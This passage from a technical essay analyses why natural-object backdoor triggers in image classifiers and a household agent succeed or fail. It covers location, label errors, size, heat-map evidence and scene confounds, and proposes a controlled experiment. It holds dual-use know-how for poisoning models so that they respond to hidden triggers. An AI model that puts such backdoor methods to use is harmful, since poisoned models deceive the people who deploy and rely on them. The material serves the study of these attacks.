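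Other attacks activated even without a similar object in view. *BEAT* used a knife or a vase as a trigger to make a household agent abandon its task and follow the attacker's plan. After ordinary training on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples, the agent also switched to that plan on up to 80 percent of inputs without the trigger. Further training on pairs of images showing the same scene with and without the object improved a combined measure of missed triggers and false alarms by up to 39 percent.

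Han and colleagues had a related problem when they used smiles as the trigger. If they left out correctly labelled, unsmiling versions of the generated faces, the model tended to accept all faces from their generator as real, smiling or not. It had apparently learned something about how the poisoned images were made. Adding the unsmiling faces limited what the model could use as the trigger, as the pairs in *BEAT* did.

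A natural dataset has no such matched pairs, but clean pictures of the same classes can partly replace them. However, clean pictures of stools may also stop the backdoor from responding to chairs that look like stools. A backdoor that responds to more of the trigger category is harder to keep from responding to other objects.

The balance depends on how common the similar objects are. Suppose 2 percent of the pictures a model receives contain a chair and another 10 percent contain a stool or bench. A broad backdoor responds to 90 percent of the chairs and 40 percent of the stools and benches. A narrow one responds to 60 percent of the chairs and 5 percent of the stools and benches.

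| Backdoor | Pictures with a chair that set it off, per 1,000 | Pictures with a stool or bench that set it off, per 1,000 | Share of responses that are accidental (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 18 | 40 | 69 |
| Narrow | 12 | 5 | 29 |

The broad backdoor has a much higher attack success rate, but more than two-thirds of its responses are unintended. These unintended responses would also lower clean accuracy by up to 4 points. The natural backdoors of 2022 lowered clean accuracy by 7 and 11 points on average, and unintended responses to similar objects could account for part of that loss.

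## Other reasons an object trigger can fail, and how to tell them apart

In the 2020 face study, clip-on earrings worked as a trigger 69 percent of the time, about as often as the natural triggers in Open Images, even though every photograph showed the same pair. So a moderate success rate is weak evidence that a trigger's instances look too different from one another. The trigger may be tiny, its labels may be wrong, it may be in a part of the image that the model hardly uses, or the model may have learned the surrounding scene instead.

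### Location

The earrings were the weakest of the seven face triggers. Adding more poisoned images didn't help much. On VGG16, attack success reached only 80 percent at an injection rate of 0.4, and by then clean accuracy had fallen to 75 percent. Wenger and colleagues considered size, content and location as causes. They ruled out size because two temporary tattoos of similar size did far better. Heat maps of the regions the model relied on suggested that location was the cause, since they highlighted the middle of the face whether or not the person wore earrings.

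The researchers then edited the earring into various positions and trained three models for each position. The attack succeeded less often as the earring moved away from the centre of the face. They also moved the bandana and the sunglasses down to the neck and trained new models.

| Trigger | Network | Attack success on the face (%) | Off the face (%) | Clean accuracy on the face (%) | Off the face (%) |
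|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | VGG16 | 99 | 69 | 100 | 91 |
| Earrings | ResNet-50 | 98 | 58 | 85 | 88 |
| Earrings | DenseNet | 100 | 86 | 93 | 63 |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98 | 72 | 100 | 93 |
| Bandana | ResNet-50 | 99 | 88 | 100 | 66 |
| Bandana | DenseNet | 98 | 95 | 94 | 64 |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99 | 81 | 100 | 90 |
| Sunglasses | ResNet-50 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 78 |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95 | 100 | 98 | 82 |

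Wenger and colleagues conclude that triggers fail when they are not on the face, regardless of the object. Their results for VGG16 and ResNet-50 support this well. On DenseNet, however, sunglasses worked slightly better as a trigger at the neck than on the face, and the main loss was in clean accuracy.

Their explanation for the lost accuracy also covers this exception. A model that can't use the trigger instead links the target label to something else the poisoned photographs share, such as facial features. These models tended to give the target label to the clean faces they misclassified. With earrings as the trigger, DenseNet misclassified 37 percent of clean faces, so a good part of its 86 percent attack success may not have depended on the earrings.

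Editing may have helped the earrings a little, because a pasted earring is never half hidden by hair. But the bandana and sunglasses were originally on the face and mostly worked less well as triggers when moved off it, so editing is unlikely to be the main reason.

Location also matters outside face recognition. *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning* (2024) reports that the attack succeeded significantly less often when the trigger moved from the centre of an object to a corner of the box around it. In *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues alternated a patch between two places during training, which enlarged the area where it worked, but only around those two places.

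Natural triggers appear in many positions in the training images, so they should be less sensitive to position than that patch. Their problem is closer to that of the earrings, because a network pretrained to name the main subject may make as little use of a doormat at the bottom edge of a dog photograph as of an earring at the edge of a face.

### Wrong and missing labels

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021) created the object labels for ImageNet in *Re-labeling ImageNet* because they wanted better labels for training ordinary classifiers. They ran a strong classifier over each picture, divided the result into a grid of 15 by 15 cells, and kept the five best-scoring classes in each cell. Wenger and colleagues converted each cell's scores into confidences and set a cut-off of 0.994 for recording an object.

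Their 20 hand-checked pictures had 14 wrong and 16 missed objects. The average ImageNet picture has 2.9 recorded objects, so 20 typical pictures would have 58. If 14 of these were wrong, 44 were right, and adding the 16 missed objects gives 60 real ones. About 24 percent of the recorded objects would then be wrong, and about 27 percent of the real objects would be missing. The error rates could be higher elsewhere, because 20 pictures is a very small sample and the same pictures were used to choose the cut-off.

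When the recognition model misses a trigger object, the image stays in the clean set, where it contradicts the poisoned images. For example, suppose two photographs each show a tiger behind a fence, and the model detects only one of the fences. That photograph gets the target label, such as "toucan", while the other keeps the label "tiger".

Let $c$ be the share of fence pictures that end up in the clean set. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, and gives the target label a probability $p$ and the correct label the rest, its average loss on these pictures is

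$$-(1-c)\ln p \;-\; c\,\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 1-c$. If 27 percent of the fences are in the clean set, the best the model can do is to answer "toucan" with a probability of 73 percent. That is still the likeliest label, so randomly missed triggers make the model less certain without usually changing its answer.

But the misses are unlikely to be random. A recognition model is more likely to miss a fence that is blurred, small or unusual, and the backdoored model then learns from the clean set that such fences are not triggers. The result would look the same as a trigger weakened by variation. The high cut-off may add to this bias. Where wire crosses the tiger's body, one grid cell contains both objects, and if the classifier divides its confidence between them, neither reaches 0.994. The fences it records would then mostly be those with some clear space around the animal.

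Wrongly recorded triggers also lower the measured success rate in testing. If 24 percent of the test pictures recorded as showing the trigger don't contain it, and the model never gives those pictures the target label, a perfect backdoor would score only about 76 percent. The 58 percent average for ImageNet would then mean success on about 76 percent of the pictures that really have the trigger (0.58 ÷ 0.76).

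People checked the labels in Open Images, and few are wrong, but many are missing. According to *The Open Images Dataset V4*, two experts searched 100 pictures for unlabelled objects and found that only 43 percent of the object classes present had a label, or 59 percent if they left out objects that were tiny, mostly hidden or mostly cut off. A clean set of pictures without a "chair" label could therefore contain many chairs. Attack success was still higher on Open Images than on ImageNet, so missing labels may do less harm than wrong ones, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

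Wenger and colleagues list label accuracy as one of two key limitations of their method. Open Images offers a partial remedy: its training set includes more than 14 million negative labels, each recording that people looked for a particular class in a picture and didn't find it. Clean pictures chosen from those with a negative label for chairs would contain far fewer unlabeled chairs.

### Size

In Open Images, 43 percent of the boxes around objects cover less than 1 percent of the picture. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, 1 percent is a square about 22 pixels wide. Of the boxed objects, 66 percent are partly hidden by another object, and 25 percent extend past the edge of the picture. These figures are for all objects, and those for a trigger category such as chairs may differ.

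The effect of trigger size depends on the attack. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) tested three methods of planting a backdoor in an object detector. When the aim was to mislabel objects, one method weakened as the trigger shrank, while the paper's own method still succeeded 75 percent of the time at the smallest size. All three methods succeeded every time at every size when the aim was to make objects disappear. A natural backdoor makes a model mislabel pictures, so small triggers could explain some of its failures.

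### The heat-map test

The heat maps from the SentiNet test suggest how often a model's answer depended on each trigger. Wenger and colleagues made them with Grad-CAM, a method that estimates which regions in a late layer raised a given label's score. They used 25 pictures for each trigger and three models with different target labels. Two authors inspected the maps independently, and a map counted as a success if either of them saw highlighting on any part of the trigger.

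| Trigger | Dataset | Maps that highlighted part of the trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Open Images | 82.6 |
| Doormat | ImageNet | 74.6 |
| Jeans | ImageNet | 57.3 |
| Chain-link fence | ImageNet | 57.3 |
| Jeans | Open Images | 41.3 |
| Wheel | Open Images | 28.0 |

With 25 different pictures per trigger, chance could shift each figure by 15 to 20 points. That could explain the gaps between chairs and doormats and between the two kinds of jeans, but the gap between chairs and wheels is too large to be due to chance.

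In the test, chairs scored high as triggers and wheels scored low, even though chairs vary widely in shape and a wheel is always roughly a circle. This counts against variation as the main difficulty in learning a trigger, but it isn't strong evidence, because chairs may have scored well simply because they are large.

Some invented sizes show how much this could matter. Suppose the highlighted area and the object are both squares, placed independently and at random in a square picture of width 1. If their widths are $a$ and $b$, and $a+b$ is at most 1, the chance that they overlap is

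$$\left(1-\frac{(1-a-b)^2}{(1-a)(1-b)}\right)^2.$$

With a highlight of width 0.4, the chance of overlap is 93 percent for a chair of width 0.5 and 29 percent for a wheel of width 0.1. Highlights unrelated to the trigger could therefore produce a larger gap than the one in the table. Real highlights aren't random, and a vehicle usually shows more than one wheel, but a test that counts any overlap still favours large objects.

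Fences scored only 57.3 percent, which doesn't fit this account. A chain-link fence can stretch across the whole picture, so nearly any highlight should touch it. The inspectors may have counted highlighting on the tiger as a miss even where wire ran across it.

Wheels are also a poor trigger because, as with skateboards, few of the ambulances and limousines attacked with them are photographed without wheels. *The Open Images Dataset V4* notes that when a car and a wheel appear in the same picture, the wheel is almost always part of the car. The clean and poisoned pictures would therefore both show wheels, and the model would need some other difference to separate them. It might, for example, rely on the viewing angle if people labelled wheels mostly in side views of whole vehicles. Having wheels in both sets would explain the low score, and choosing wheels that look more alike would not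 raise it.

Jeans may have a similar problem with people. A photograph of a guitar and jeans nearly always shows a guitarist, whereas many guitar photographs without jeans show only the guitar. The model could reduce its loss by learning to detect a person instead of jeans. The 2022 search excluded people as triggers, but a model trained with a jeans trigger could still learn to respond to them. A map that highlighted the guitarist's face or hands would count as a miss, which fits the 41.3 percent for jeans in Open Images.

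How well Grad-CAM finds triggers is also uncertain. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested it on backdoored models with known square triggers. On ResNet-50, the highlighted region generally covered the whole trigger but could be much too large. For a small square in the corner, the trigger and the highlighted box shared only 16 percent of their combined area, so a box containing the whole trigger would be about six times the trigger's size. On VGG16, the highlighted region covered only a small part of the trigger.

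Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, got worse results on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. The most strongly highlighted region missed the trigger even when the attack had worked. Covering that region with a black square left attack success on ResNet-50 about the same (35 percent before and 37 after), so the region was evidently not what caused the answer. On a vision transformer, the same procedure cut success from 61 to 16 percent. Their attack hid the trigger from the training images, which may be why their results differ from those of Lin, Lee and Celik. A map that misses the wheel therefore doesn't prove that the wheel had no effect.

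### The scene as the trigger

A model could learn an object's usual surroundings as its trigger, such as the doorstep under a doormat or the zoo enclosure behind a chain-link fence. The backdoor could still work fairly well on test pictures from the same collection. If 70 percent of the doormat pictures showed a doorstep, a backdoor that responded only to doorsteps would succeed about 70 percent of the time, even if every doormat were identical.

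Ordinary classifiers use such clues. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, trained models on pictures with the main object removed. The models still chose the right one of nine broad classes 40 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures was right only 18 percent of the time on one such set of backgrounds. This suggests that a network can learn to use surroundings much more than it normally does if they predict the training labels, as they would when a trigger nearly always appears in the same kind of scene.

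Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found a weaker effect across all the ImageNet classes. They cut objects out of photographs and filled the gaps with an image-editing model. Six classifiers still predicted the missing object's class in 13.3 percent of the pictures on average. Placing the object on a plain background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. The object therefore matters more than its surroundings when it is the main subject, but a trigger is usually a minor part of its picture, so the surroundings may matter more.

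*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) found, however, that detectors' confidence in a trigger stayed steady across ten different backgrounds, while their confidence in several ordinary objects fluctuated. So a backdoor can respond to its trigger more consistently than a classifier responds to most objects. But an attacker who edits a trigger into many scenes trains the model to ignore the scene, and an object that was already in the photograph, such as a doormat, is not edited into other scenes this way.

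A direct test would be to remove the trigger from the picture and leave the rest unchanged. If the model still gives the target label to a doorstep without its doormat, the doormat wasn't necessary for that label.

### A test that isolates variation

To measure the effect of variation, an experiment has to vary only the variety of the trigger. It could use chairs as the trigger and build three training sets, each with 600 poisoned images. The poisoned images in the first set would all show one subtype, such as office chairs. The second set would have 200 images of each of three subtypes, and the third would have 60 images of each of ten. The clean images would be the same in all three sets.

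Several details could spoil the comparison:

- Office chairs might simply be better triggers than deckchairs, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with different subtypes in the one-subtype set. They should also vary which subtypes they keep out of training.
- No individual chair should appear in both training and testing, or the model could succeed by recognising that chair.
- People should check every picture for chairs, including the clean ones.
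- The chairs should have the same range of sizes and positions in each set. The boxes in Open Images make this possible, along with its records of which objects are partly hidden or cut off.

Scenes are harder to match, because office chairs are usually in offices and deckchairs outdoors. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into other backgrounds, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the backgrounds least related to the object than on the most closely related ones. A deckchair in an office might therefore fail as a trigger because of the office. One solution is to paste cut-out chairs of every subtype into the same backgrounds at the same sizes and positions, and check the main results on unedited photographs.

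Researchers would measure each model's attack success on new chairs of the subtypes in its training data, on chairs of subtypes absent from that data, and on test scenes with the chair edited out. Filling in the space where the chair was can leave traces, so they should also fill an equally large patch elsewhere in the picture while keeping the chair. If that also lowers attack success, the editing is partly responsible for the drop after the chair is removed.

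The explanations predict different results. The rows on size and labels describe what should happen if these problems remain despite the matching and checking.

| Explanation | Seen subtypes | Unseen subtypes | Chair removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation weakens the trigger | High with one subtype, lower with three and ten | Low with one subtype, higher with ten | Low |
| The model learns a feature common to all chairs | High in all three sets | Nearly as high as for seen subtypes | Low |
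| Chairs are too small or badly placed | Similar in all three sets, and higher for large, central chairs | Same pattern | Low |
| Labels are wrong or missing | Similar in all three sets, and higher after another check | Same pattern | Low |
| The model learns the scene | Similar in all three sets | About the same as for seen subtypes | Nearly as high as with the chair |

"Low" here means close to the share of ordinary clean pictures that get the target label, which the researchers should measure for each model. More than one explanation can apply at once. If the attack succeeded on 80 percent of pictures with the chair and 30 percent without it, the scene or a general bias towards the target label would account for some of the successes and the chair for most of the rest.

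The first row depends on the number of images. With 6,000 poisoned images instead of 600, ten subtypes might work as well as one, so a second run with more images would show whether variation limits the trigger or only means the model needs more images to learn it. Scoring each subtype separately would also reveal the mixture described earlier, in which common chairs nearly always activate the backdoor and rare ones seldom do.

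### How many test pictures it takes

For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent pictures, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 68 percent on 100 pictures, the margin of error is $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.68 \times 0.32 / 100}$, or about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 59 to 77 percent. If the 100 pictures were divided equally among ten subtypes, the margin for a subtype with the same rate would be about 29 points, which is too wide to distinguish good subtypes from bad ones.

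Comparing two models takes more pictures, since both rates are uncertain. An experiment would need about 360 pictures per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 68 and 58 percent. The chair-removal test can use fewer because it compares each picture with an edited copy of itself.

These margins hold only if the pictures are independent, so ten photographs of the same chair shouldn't count as ten separate samples. They also don't include differences between training runs. In the 2022 experiments, the ImageNet average had a spread of 10 points across triggers and target labels, and testing more pictures wouldn't reduce that. The researchers would have to train several models for each set of chairs, with different target labels, and compare the averages.
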